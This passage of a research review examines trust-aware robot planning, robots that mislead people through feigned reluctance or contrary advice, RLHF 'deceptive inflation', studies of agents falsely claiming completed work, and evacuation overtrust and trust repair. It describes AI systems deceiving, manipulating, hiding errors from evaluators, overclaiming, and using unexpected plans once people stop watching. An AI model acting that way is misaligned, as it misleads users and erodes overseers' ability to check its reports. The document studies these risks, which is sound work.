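| 4 (highest) | 500 | 19 | 23% | Cheap plan |

In the experiment's version of the model, *P* is 0 for the low-cost plan, so trust falls whenever the supervisor watches the robot follow it. At level 2, the low-cost plan would lower trust 64% of the time, while an explicable plan is certain to raise trust but costs six units more.

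None of these rules includes a failure by the robot. Trust falls only when the supervisor sees something unexpected, so how trust rises to the top level does not depend on the robot's reliability.

### The rover demonstration

Zahedi and Sreedharan first tried the planner on a simulated Mars rover supervised by an astronaut. The rover can carry soil, rock and metal samples together, but the astronaut believes it must empty its store before collecting each new sample, and must send soil and metal data before taking a picture. The astronaut therefore expects longer plans than necessary, and the rover's own plans look impossible to them.

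The supervisor had a 100% chance of monitoring at the lowest trust level, and a 74%, 49% and 24% chance at successively higher levels. The resulting policy used explicable plans at the three lower levels and the more efficient plan at the highest. Starting from the lowest level, its expected value was −179.34, compared with −415.89 for a rover that always used explicable plans, so its expected loss was 57% smaller.

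### The experiment with supervisors

The researchers then recruited 79 students to supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds. The robot moved around a grid map, fetching coffee or reaching a marked point, and participants saw a map that differed from the robot's. In each round they could either monitor the robot and stop it if they chose, or label images for extra points. Participants earned 100 points for labelling and 100 if the robot succeeded. They lost 200 if it failed and earned 50 if they stopped it. These figures imply that a person who can recognize a failing plan should monitor only if they think the robot has less than a 60% chance of success.

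After each round, participants rated their trust on Muir's four questions, and the average rating determined the next task. One group's robot followed the trust-aware policy from the table. The other groups' robots always used the explicable plan, always used the optimal plan, or chose between the two at random.

Zahedi and Sreedharan excluded everyone who monitored in three or fewer rounds, because those participants had seen too little of the robot. They do not list the resulting group sizes, but their test statistics imply the numbers below.

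| | Trust-aware | Always explicable | Random | Always cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited | 24 | 18 | 20 | 17 |
| Kept (calculated) | 18 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Change in trust, round 1 to round 10 (Cohen's *d*) | 0.84 | 1.59 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Trust is supposed to reduce monitoring, but the exclusion rule removed the people who monitored least, some of whom may have stopped watching because they trusted the robot. It also removed 44% of the always-explicable group but only 25% of the trust-aware group, so the remaining participants in the two groups may differ in more than the robot they saw.

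### Costs and trust in the experiment

Team performance was the cost of the robot's plans plus the minutes the person spent monitoring, at about three minutes a round. The average total was 155.97 with the trust-aware robot and 3,170.20 with the always-explicable one (t = 9.63, p < 0.00001).

The published standard deviations are 41.18 and 4,044.63, but the second cannot be an ordinary standard deviation. The total cost over ten rounds could be at most about 5,030, so a group with an average of 3,170 could have a standard deviation of at most about 2,500. Dividing each published figure by the square root of one less than the group size gives about 10 and 1,348. These values reproduce the published t exactly, so they are probably correct. Costs in the always-explicable group still varied widely from person to person.

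Nearly all of the gap comes from the fourth task. Its explicable plan costs 500, more than three times the trust-aware team's average for all ten rounds, while the lower-cost plan saves only 2 to 9 units in each of the other tasks. Since trust determined the task, people who trusted the always-explicable robot saw its highest-cost plan more often. If that plan had cost twice as much as the lower-cost one, roughly the ratio in tasks 2 and 3, the group's average would have been about 300 instead of 3,170. The trust-aware team would probably still have had the lower average, but the size of the gap depends on the costs the designers assigned to clearing and crossing rubble.

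The robot's lack of an option to explain its route matters most in this task. On the participants' map, the expected route took 13 steps and the robot's route took 19. A message saying that the shorter way was blocked could have made the robot's route explicable without several rounds of trust-building.

Average trust in the last round, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.74 for the trust-aware robot, 0.546 for the random one (p = 0.032) and 0.385 for the always-cheap one (p = 0.0008). Trust grew most with the always-explicable robot, but not significantly more than with the trust-aware robot (p = 0.149). Because these two groups had only 10 and 18 people, the study could have missed a sizeable difference between them.

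Under Zahedi and Sreedharan's own model, the trust-aware robot does not catch up with the always-explicable robot over longer periods, although they expect it to. The always-explicable robot climbs to the top trust level and stays there, while the trust-aware robot drops a level whenever the supervisor catches it using a low-cost plan. With the estimated monitoring rates, the trust-aware robot would spend only about 57% of its time at the top level in the long run, and the supervisor would monitor about 37% of its tasks, compared with 23% for the always-explicable robot. The trust-aware planner can still achieve a lower overall cost despite the extra monitoring, because its low-cost plans save so much.

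Watching an unexpected plan may also harm trust less than the planner assumes. In *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) showed 21 people a video of a robot that was supposed to put a purple block in a bowl in the easiest way. It ignored a purple block within easy reach and removed two red blocks to get another from underneath. Trust rose after the video (p = 0.02). Ratings of the robot's performance rose sharply (*d* = 1.21), while ratings of how well people understood and could predict its method hardly changed (*d* = 0.10). However, these participants could not stop the robot, whereas a supervisor who stops an unexpected plan never sees it succeed. The plan also looked wasteful rather than impossible.

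### If the robot's model is correct

The planner relies on the assumption that the robot's model of the task is correct. If it is, a supervisor who stops an unexpected plan is always mistaken, and monitoring can only take time and interrupt plans that would have worked. Complete trust is then accurate, so the robot can build as much trust as possible without causing overtrust. Zahedi and Sreedharan acknowledge in a remark that the assumption is central and may not always hold.

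The assumption also means that the planner treats the robot's model as correct whenever the two models differ. If the supervisor's map shows a wall where the robot's map shows a corridor, the planner treats the wall as the supervisor's misunderstanding. But the robot's map may be out of date, so the disagreement is a reason to check. The planner instead uses the plan that takes the robot less effort when the supervisor is least likely to see it.

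*To Monitor Or Not* (Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2019), an earlier paper from the same group, analysed the supervisor's side of the problem using a robot that delivers coffee and a parcel. The robot's plan cost is 10 units if it carries both on one tray and 14 if it makes two trips, but some supervisors consider the shared tray unsafe because the coffee could spill. If nobody ever watches, the robot uses the shared tray because that plan has the lower cost. Sengupta and colleagues calculated that watching about a third of the time is enough to make two trips the robot's better choice.

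Thirty-two students divided an hour between watching the robot and marking exam papers for pay. In the first trial, 18 watched more than necessary, nine watched too little and five came close to the best division. Most moved towards it over five trials, with feedback after each.

Sengupta and colleagues end by warning that, over repeated interactions, a robot could behave safely until people stop watching and then betray their trust when the stakes are high. The 2023 planner follows much the same sequence, using expected plans first and unexpected ones once monitoring has fallen. This is harmless under the assumption that the unexpected plans are safe.

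### Uncertainty and the off-switch game

For a robot that is unsure of its model, Zahedi and Sreedharan suggest adding a small probability that it fails when nobody is watching, and that this failure brings a large penalty and a rapid loss of trust. Depending on the values used, this could stop the robot from building complete trust it does not deserve. They compare deliberately making a robot uncertain with the off-switch game's recommendation.

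Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that, in that game, a robot that is unsure what a person wants gains by waiting for that person to decide, if the person is competent. Suppose the robot gives an action a 90% chance of being worth 10 points to the person and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Acting at once is worth 4 points on average, and switching off is worth 0. A competent person allows the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 9 points on average. The 5-point gain comes from avoiding a 10% chance of losing 50 points.

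However, someone who always stopped the bad action but also stopped the good one 60% of the time would reduce the value of waiting to 3.6 points, and the robot would do better to act at once. The supervisor in Zahedi and Sreedharan's model behaves this way, because they have the wrong map and stop plans that would succeed. Zahedi and Sreedharan's proposed correction therefore assumes instead that the robot may be wrong and that a watching supervisor can prevent at least some of the resulting failures.

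The comparison is inexact because the off-switch robot is uncertain about what the person wants, while the supervised robot is uncertain about the world. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that knows exactly what a person wants may still choose something disastrous because it lacks a fact that the person has. Their game also includes only one decision, and the person is already present and loses nothing by deciding. Benavoli and colleagues likewise leave repeated interaction to future work.

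In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait for a person but less useful. Even when the person is rational, it is sometimes better for the robot to act without waiting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the example of an assistant that knows which operating system version some code works on, while only the user knows which version is installed. Because each lacks what the other knows, the best joint policy can have the assistant sometimes run the code without asking.

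### When unmonitored work stops paying

A simple condition shows how much the correct-model assumption matters. Let *q* be the probability that the cheap plan fails when nobody is watching, and *L* the loss if it does. Assume for now that the explicable plan never fails. The cheap plan then has an expected cost of

*C*_cheap + *qL*

and the explicable plan costs *C*_explicable. The cheap plan pays only while

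*qL* < *C*_explicable − *C*_cheap

The right-hand side is the cost saved by the lower-cost plan. If *qL* exceeds it, the team is worse off when an unwatched robot uses that plan. Zahedi and Sreedharan's planner sets *q* to zero, so the condition holds however large the loss is.

The following table applies the condition to the four tasks in their experiment, with an illustrative loss of 1,000 units.

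| Task | Cost saved by the cheap plan | Cheap plan pays if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 481 | 48.1% |

A robot with a 1% chance of an unseen failure should use the explicable plan in the first three tasks and the more efficient plan in the fourth. If the loss were 100,000 units, perhaps because someone could be hurt, the robot should use the efficient plan in the fourth task only if the chance of an unseen failure were below about 0.5%.

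The condition needs adjusting in more complex cases. If the explicable plan can also fail, *q* should be the difference between the two failure rates. If the explicable plan needs monitoring and the other plan does not, the supervisor's time counts as part of the saving. Three minutes of monitoring at one unit per minute would raise the limit in the first task from 0.2% to 0.5%. The condition resembles the general payoff condition for extra trust, but here the robot both chooses between two plans and influences whether the person can intervene.

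A penalty for unseen failures may change the robot's plans without lowering trust. Under the published rules, every explicable plan raises trust, so a robot that switches to explicable plans because its more efficient ones are too risky still reaches the highest trust level. If its explicable plans also fail occasionally, the supervisor will stop watching even though the robot still needs monitoring. With only these two kinds of plan, the robot can lower trust before a failure does only by letting the supervisor see something unexpected, which is close to the deliberate failures of Chen and colleagues' robot. Asking the supervisor to watch would be more direct, but the planner has no such action.

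Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, analyses when such a request works. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast retrieval from a high shelf, which is worth an average of 430 units if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. The operator cannot inspect the shelf and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so she values the retrieval at 49 units and lets it go ahead. Stopping it would make sense only if she put the chance of a hazard, *q*, above 34%, where *q* × 840 exceeds (1 − *q*) × 430.

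The robot's sensors, however, have detected that a bracket is about to give way. Asking for oversight loses the team 100 units. If the operator would ignore the warning implied by a request and rely on her original estimate, asking achieves nothing, so the robot stays silent and carries out a retrieval worth −840. If both understand a request as a warning, the robot asks, she stops the retrieval, and the team loses only the 100 units. She could also learn about the hazard from experience, but 90% of hazardous retrievals end with a toppled stack or a dropped item. A robot that can recognize its doubtful plans could therefore carry out the others unwatched, if its supervisor knows what a request means.

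## Misleading actions that emerge from optimization

A request for oversight from Tong's warehouse robot could warn its operator only if she understood what the request meant. The effect of any other action also depends on why the person thinks the robot took it. A planner that predicts these interpretations will choose some actions because of the conclusions people will draw from them, and those conclusions may be false. The robot can mislead people without being programmed to if its model predicts that they will make a particular mistake and its objective improves when they do.

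### Feigned reluctance

*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) studies a robot whose human partner does not know the robot's goal. The robot models this person as "trusting", meaning that they assume it acts only to pursue its goal and never to influence them. The person's belief about the goal becomes part of the state. Since the robot can predict how each action will change that belief, it can plan with an ordinary MDP.

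In the paper's example, a robot and a person set a table over two rounds. Either can bring up to two plates in a round, but they cannot both carry in the same round. Each scores one point for every plate on the table at the end. For effort, each loses a personal weight times the square of the number of plates they carry in each round. The weight is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person, who does not know the robot's weight.

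Carrying one plate is worthwhile if the weight on effort is below 1. A second plate adds one point but raises the effort penalty by three times the weight, so it is worthwhile only if the weight is below 1/3. A straightforward robot with a weight of 0.2 would therefore bring two plates in each round.

The planner has the robot bring one plate instead. A trusting person concludes that its weight is between 1/3 and 1. If they first considered all weights from 0 to 1.5 equally likely, their average estimate is now 0.67, more than three times the true value. They expect little more from the robot and bring two plates themselves in the second round.

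| | Robot carries (round 1, round 2) | Person carries | Plates on the table | Robot's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward robot | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 4 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Robot that feigns reluctance | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 3 | 2.8 | 2 |

The robot gains 0.4 points and the person loses 2. A robot that maximized the sum of the two scores would carry all four plates, so the incentive to mislead depends on the difference in goals as well as on the person's mistake. The robot doesn't need to inflate trust, because the person already believes it acts straightforwardly. It exploits that belief to make them underestimate what it can do.

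A person who realizes that the robot may be pretending is harder to mislead, though not immune. With the same initial beliefs, such a person estimates the weight at 0.57 and still carries the plates. But if they start out fairly sure that the weight is low, one missing plate does not change their mind, and the robot carries all four. A trusting person with that initial belief raises their estimate to 0.43, which is above 1/3, so they carry the plates and lose two points by taking the robot at face value.

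### When misleading helps both sides

In Losey and Sadigh's next simulation, the robot and a simulated person push a table towards a goal one metre away. Both lose points if the table is far from the goal after ten seconds, and each loses points for their own effort. The robot's weight on effort averages 5, but the person initially estimates it at about 0.1, so they expect the robot to do most of the pushing. They revise this estimate whenever the robot's push differs from the one they predicted.

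The planner began by pulling the table away from the goal. The simulated person inferred that the robot had little interest in getting it there and took over. Losey and Sadigh compared this robot with one that planned as if the person already knew its goal and one that planned as if it could make the person believe anything. The robot that pulled the table away used more effort than either, but the table finished closer to the goal. Both the robot and its partner had lower total costs than their counterparts in the other two cases.

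Both sides gained because the person initially underestimated the robot's weight by a factor of about 50, so raising the estimate made it more accurate, at least at first. Losey and Sadigh chose these starting values because they produce interesting behaviour, so the result shows that such an action can benefit both sides but not how often it would. As with Chen and colleagues' deliberate failures, the robot could not speak, and a simple message might have worked just as well.

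The strategy also depends on the person learning from what they see. When the robot expected its partner to learn but the simulated partner never changed their estimate, the backward pulls were wasted, and the other two robots could do better. Assuming a faster learner reduced this risk, because the robot then expected to need fewer pulls.

In an experiment based on the same idea, ten volunteers used a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum on a moving cart while a virtual robot also applied forces to it. Each person completed five trials with a robot that always helped and five with one that began by pushing the pendulum off balance. Both robots were meant to keep the pendulum upright, but the second was also meant to make people do more of the work.

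With the second robot, the pendulum spent less time upright (p < 0.05), but participants spent more time controlling it (p < 0.001). Their average agreement that the robot wanted the pendulum upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Yet they felt they understood the two robots about equally well (5.45 and 5.05, p = 0.38), so many seem to have been misled without noticing.

The experiment used fixed rules inspired by the model. It therefore supports the claim that unhelpful actions can make people take over, but it does not test whether a planner would find those actions by itself. Losey and Sadigh suggest using the method in rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much leaves the patient with too little to do. The patient and the robot might share a goal, but the method would still rely on giving the patient a false impression of what the robot was trying to do.

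### People who do the opposite of what they are told

Misleading actions can also emerge when the human and robot share a payoff. Guo and colleagues simulated a team searching 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site first and advises the person whether to put on heavy protective gear before entering. The gear protects the person but slows the team. The losses below, calculated from the published figures for health and time lost, apply to the whole team.

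| | Person wears gear | Person goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Threat present | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

With these costs, wearing the gear is the better choice if the probability of a threat is above about 47%. The person follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to their trust. Guo and colleagues compared two trust-behaviour models, which differ in what the person does the rest of the time:

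- In the disuse model, the person ignores the robot and relies on their own judgement, based on an intelligence report that they received before the mission.
- In the reverse-psychology model, the person does the opposite of what the robot advises.

Suppose the probability of a threat is 80% according to both the robot's scan and the intelligence report, so the person should wear the gear. The next table shows the expected cost of honest advice ("wear it") and contrary advice ("don't wear it"), calculated from the published rules.

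| Trust | Reverse psychology, honest advice | Reverse psychology, contrary advice | Disuse, honest advice | Disuse, contrary advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 64.9 | 83.1 | 60.0 | 84.3 |
| 0.5 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 61.8 | 77.0 |
| 0.2 | 83.1 | 64.9 | 63.7 | 69.7 |

Under the reverse psychology model, a person with trust of 0.2 does the opposite of the robot's advice 80% of the time. The robot can therefore get them to wear the gear 80% of the time by advising against it, which is as often as honest advice works on someone with trust of 0.8. Low trust is as useful to the planner as high trust. The least useful level is 0.5, where the person's action doesn't depend on the advice.

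The planner can also gain by lowering trust further. Contrary advice is usually wrong, so giving it lowers trust and makes later contrary advice more effective. Failures count double in these simulations, so trust also falls faster than it rises. The best policy therefore switched to contrary advice while trust was still slightly above neutral, except at the last site, where future trust no longer mattered.

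Guo and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated missions for each combination of what the robot assumed about people and how they really behaved. These are the results for a robot with accurate sensors that planned only for the team's score. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Robot assumes | Person follows | Score, initial trust 0.67 | Final trust | Score, initial trust 0.33 | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
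| Reverse psychology | Reverse psychology | −798 | 0.60 | −768 | 0.22 |
| Reverse psychology | Disuse | −716 | 0.60 | −809 | 0.22 |
| Disuse | Disuse | −700 | 0.63 | −711 | 0.48 |
| Disuse | Reverse psychology | −801 | 0.63 | −878 | 0.48 |

When the reverse-psychology model was right, teams that started with low trust did better than teams that started with high trust, and the robot lowered that low trust further. Its advice had become so poor that the person was right to distrust it, but they could not tell that it was capable of giving good advice. If the person followed the disuse model instead and started with low trust, wrongly assuming reverse psychology lost the team 98 points.

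The simulations had no human participants. Guo and colleagues cite research in which people used reverse psychology on one another, but it is much less clear whether someone who distrusts a robot would reliably do the opposite of what it advises. They also warn that contrary advice could eventually make people stop using the robot. The disuse model would then be the accurate one, and the strategy would fail.

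### Why the disuse model produces no manipulation

In the disuse model, rejected advice has no effect on what the person does, so contrary advice can influence them only if they follow it and make the choice that the robot considers worse. Honest advice is therefore better at every level of trust, as the table of expected costs shows, and the planner never gave contrary advice under this model.

The planner still assigned a higher value to high trust than to low trust, because it treated its own scan as the truth. It therefore calculated that the team did better whenever the person followed its advice instead of their own judgement. When Guo and colleagues made the planner treat the intelligence report as the truth instead, its calculations favoured leaving the decision to the person, and low trust became more valuable than high trust.

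The value of trust in this model thus depends on which information the planner treats as accurate. In some of the team simulations, the robot's sensors were no more accurate than the intelligence report, but the planner worked the same way. Such a robot could give only honest advice and still aim for more trust than its sensors' accuracy justifies.

### The same strategy, learned from recorded games

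*ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) found that a robot could learn from examples to give contrary advice. The study used a simplified version of the card game Cheat, in which an opponent puts cards face down and announces their rank. The robot's teammate must decide whether to accuse the opponent of lying. The robot has the correct answer and advises the teammate, who does not know that the robot has it.

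All the players were simulated. The teammate's trust followed a Beta model, and a distrustful teammate tended to do the opposite of what the robot advised. Yu and colleagues recorded 8,000 games in which the robot gave random advice, and used part of this data to train a policy by reinforcement learning. The policy was trained to maximize a reward that depended only on how many cards each side gained or lost.

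| | Teammate decides correctly, trust below 0.5 | Teammate decides correctly, trust above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random advice | 53% | 62% |
| Learned policy | 73% | 74% |

The learned policy worked almost equally well at high and low trust, as the symmetry in the protective-gear simulation would suggest. At low trust, it successfully used contrary advice 3,484 times when the opponent was lying and 454 times when the opponent was honest. The two situations carry different risks for the robot. If the opponent is lying, the robot advises against an accusation, the teammate accuses anyway, and the cards show that the advice was wrong. If the opponent is honest, the robot advises an accusation, the teammate stays silent, and the cards remain face down.

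The robot therefore misled its teammate mostly when the teammate would find out. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the larger gain from catching a lying opponent. The resulting loss of trust may also not have deterred the robot, because it made the next piece of contrary advice more likely to work. A real teammate might conclude that the robot was deceiving them and stop listening altogether. Yu and colleagues regard that collapse of trust as the main danger. To discourage the robot from misleading its teammate, they also tested rewards that include trust, as Guo and colleagues did.

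### Deceptive inflation

The robots described so far mislead people by seeming less willing or less competent than they are. Systems trained on human approval have the opposite incentive. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs from an AI system, and training makes the system produce more of what they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when these people see only part of what the system did.

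In one example, an assistant installs two programs, and the evaluator sees only a log. The second installation may fail, but the assistant can run it with a command that hides error messages. If the log contains no message about the second program, the evaluator must guess whether the assistant never tried to install it or hid a failure. An evaluator who thinks hiding is unlikely prefers the clean log to one with an error, so the assistant learns during training to hide errors.

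The formal definitions compare the true value of the system's behaviour with the value it appears to have, given what the evaluator sees and believes. When the apparent value is higher, the difference is the overestimation error. When it is lower, the difference is the underestimation error. Averaged over everything that might happen under a given policy,

apparent value = true value + average overestimation − average underestimation

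Training selects the policy with the highest apparent value. If that policy looks better than the best one but is actually worse, evaluators must overestimate its value more than the best policy's, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the greater overestimation "deceptive inflation". They call the reduced underestimation "overjustification", in which the system sacrifices real value to make a good impression. For example, an assistant might fill the log with unwanted detail to prove that an installation worked. Their proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

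The incentive to cause overestimation is more direct in RLHF than in trust-aware planning, where the robot benefits from trust only through what the person then does. An RLHF system is rewarded for the evaluator's good opinion itself, so it benefits from being overestimated even if nobody acts on that opinion. The gap between apparent and true value would disappear if evaluators knew the system's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, but Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic.

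The table sorts the cases by whether goals are shared and by how the misleading action affects trust. It includes the deliberate failures of Chen and colleagues' robot for comparison.

| Misleading action | Goals | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing one plate instead of two | Different | Exploits belief in the robot's straightforwardness and lowers what the person expects of it |
| Pulling the table backwards or unbalancing the pendulum | Partly shared | Same as above |
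| Dropping a bottle on purpose | Shared | Lowers trust so that the person takes the glass |
| Giving contrary advice about gear or cards | Shared | Exploits low trust and often lowers it further |
| Hiding an error message | Meant to be shared, but training rewards approval | Raises the evaluator's opinion above what the work deserves |

Only the last row shows trust inflation. In the other rows, the planner gained by making people do more themselves or by steering people who already distrusted it. A shared payoff can favour inflation under the conditions described above, such as when people are too cautious, but these simulations did not create those conditions.

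### Experiments with assistants trained on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They used standard methods and did not instruct the models to deceive. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

RLHF raised evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed how many outputs were correct. In one version of the question-answering task, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65% after. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run.

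In *RLHS*, a later experiment, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tracked how people's decisions turned out. They trained two shopping assistants that knew the features of several products, which customers could learn only by asking. One assistant learned from ratings that simulated customers gave right after the conversation, and the other from ratings they gave after finding out whether their purchase met their needs. The researchers then tested both assistants with 200 real participants.

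| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Buying nothing scored zero for benefit, and on average customers would have done better to buy nothing than to use the first assistant, which sometimes claimed that products had features they lacked. Customers were about equally satisfied with both assistants at first, so their immediate opinions gave almost no indication of which one had served them better. This is strong evidence that the timing of feedback matters, at least for small models and simple purchases.

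*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared an assistant's claims about a feature with what it had been told. When the assistant had been told that the feature was absent, it claimed the feature was present in 11.8% of cases before RLHF and 67.9% after. When it had no information about the feature, it made positive claims in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% after.

### Agents that report on their own work

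An agent that works through many steps and then summarizes them gives its user much the same partial view as the log in Lang and colleagues' example. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded three small models for correct answers without checking how they got them, and use of a forbidden source of answers rose from under 1% to over 99%. But in a separate role-playing test, training for reward lowered the largest model's rate of deception from 69% to 31%, so the effect depends on the task.

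Larger agents often overstate what they have done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review large sets of files, such as the code for a billing service, and compared the models' reports with records of which files they had opened. Agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In their reports on these incomplete reviews, agents falsely claimed a full review 52.8% of the time and did not mention the unread files another 27.5% of the time. Agents that made the false claim missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

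These rates come from scenarios that the researchers made demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The experiment did not compare models before and after training, so it cannot show that human approval was the cause. Smyth and colleagues suggest deceptive inflation as one explanation. Another is that the training tasks were so easy that whenever the agents reported finishing one, they had, so the models never learned the difference between completing a task and claiming to have completed it.

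OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. In response, it gave models impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released later, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

Simple requests can also produce false reports. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tested four open-weight models that had no tools and no description of their environment. In 37.2% of responses, the model promised something it could not deliver, and in another 8.7% it claimed to have done something it had not, such as setting a reminder. The model openly declined in 41.2% of responses, so the models could recognize the limitation at least some of the time.

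Agents may falsely claim success much less often when the user can check the result. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with agents from eight model families. The agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, or about one in ten of all conversations in each area. They did so in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could independently check the state of the system. The telecom tasks may have differed in other ways, and Advani calls for more settings of this kind before attributing the difference to checking.

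## After a robot fails: continued overtrust and trust repair

A person who can check a robot's work will eventually see it fail. The trust dynamics models predict that trust then drops, usually by more than a success would raise it. In some experiments, however, people kept relying on a robot minutes after watching it make obvious mistakes. In others, most people stopped relying on the robot, but one well-timed sentence from it persuaded many of them to start again. A planner that can choose such a sentence can raise trust without the robot succeeding at anything.

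### A faulty guide and a staged fire

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, used a real robot in a staged fire. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. It led each of 26 volunteers to a conference room, 13 of them efficiently. It led the other 13 into a wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one.

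In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm, while the volunteers sat behind a closed door with a survey and a magazine article. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit in red and pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had entered through, which was marked with exit signs, was in another direction.

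All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it get lost on the way to a meeting room. The researchers had expected those 13 to ignore it. Because that group is small, its result is by calculation compatible with a true rate of following as low as 75%, but even that would be high after such a failure.

The figure of 26 may leave some people out. The technology blog Ubergizmo (2016) reported that 30 people took part, that the researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons, and that another two stayed in the room. Counting the two who stayed would make the rate 26 out of 28, or 93%.

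Small follow-up studies tested other failures. In one, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter told participants that it had broken down. In another, it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. People began to question the robot when it made an obvious error during the emergency, but most still didn't leave the way they had come in. Wagner's *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* reports that two of the follow-up groups had five and six people, too few for a reliable rate.

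Wagner also reports that participants gave the emergency low scores for realism. Few noticed the exit sign, and their attention was on the robot. Those who missed the sign were not choosing the robot over it, and any who suspected that the fire was staged risked little by following. Participants did say they trusted the robot, but following it shows only that they relied on it. The experiment did not establish how likely they thought it was to get them out.

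### The opposite result in a virtual building

The same research group had already run a similar test in simulation, with a very different result. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), online participants followed a simulated robot to a meeting room and then had 30 seconds to escape a fire. In the emergency, 71% followed the robot if it had led them to the meeting room efficiently, but only 24% did if it had made a detour through and around another room.

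Researchers have offered several explanations for the difference. The Georgia Tech account suggests that the real robot became an authority figure under time pressure. *The Development of Overtrust* (2021) suggests that people in danger are more willing to hand over responsibility. However, the low realism scores are evidence against any explanation that depends on participants fearing for their safety, and the two experiments differed in too many ways to isolate one cause. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) concludes that simulated evacuations need support from real-world experiments, because laboratory results may not apply to real emergencies.

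Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) later ran a larger physical experiment, reported in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*. They set off a smoke alarm without warning while a robot offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. There were 112 participants in all, and 95.28% followed the robot. The evidence that people will follow a physical robot is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they will follow one that has just failed.

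A trust model fitted to the virtual experiment would predict that about three in four people would ignore a robot that had got lost, so a planner using that model would assign a high value to regaining their trust. In the real building, almost everyone still followed the robot, so the useful action would have been to make people look for the exit sign.

### What each kind of repair is meant to change

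Esterwood and Robert (2022), in a review of the subject, define trust repair as an effort to restore trust after an actual or perceived violation. It usually takes one of four forms:

- An apology admits the failure and expresses regret. It is meant to show that the robot recognizes what it did wrong.
- A denial puts the blame elsewhere, so that the person does not count the failure against the robot.
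- A promise commits the robot to doing better. It is meant to change what the person expects of the next attempt, whatever they think of the last one.
- An explanation gives a cause. It can persuade the person that the failure belongs to particular conditions, or that someone has removed the cause.

Real messages often combine these. In one apology from Wagner's evacuation studies, the robot blamed its own camera and said it had fixed the camera. In another, it blamed programmers for supplying the wrong map. It is unclear which kind of blame works better. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a framework for detecting and repairing robot failures, cites experiments in which apologies that accepted the blame did better than denials. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a navigation study in which blaming external factors was the most effective explanation.

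### Timing and content

The detour in the virtual building dependably reduced people's reliance on the robot, so Robinette and colleagues could test what restored it. They recruited 480 people and analysed results from 319. The robot apologized for taking so long or promised to be a better guide, using a speech bubble. The message appeared either when the robot reached the meeting room or later, when it offered to lead people out of the fire. In a third message, shown only during the emergency, the robot told people that its exit was closer.

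Neither an apology (p = 0.086) nor a promise (p = 0.144) made straight after the detour had a significant effect on how many people later followed the robot. All three messages significantly increased that number when given during the emergency (p < 0.001 for each), and with the apology or promise, about as many people followed the robot as followed the efficient one. An empty speech bubble did not produce a significant increase (p = 0.110), so drawing attention to the robot was probably not enough.

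The evidence that timing matters is stronger for promises than for apologies. The late promise did significantly better than the early one (p = 0.003), but the late and early apologies did not differ significantly (p = 0.089). The researchers also excluded the 29% of otherwise usable participants who could not identify the robot's message afterwards. People in the control groups had no message to remember, so the exclusion may have left the repair groups with more attentive people, which could have exaggerated the effect of the messages.

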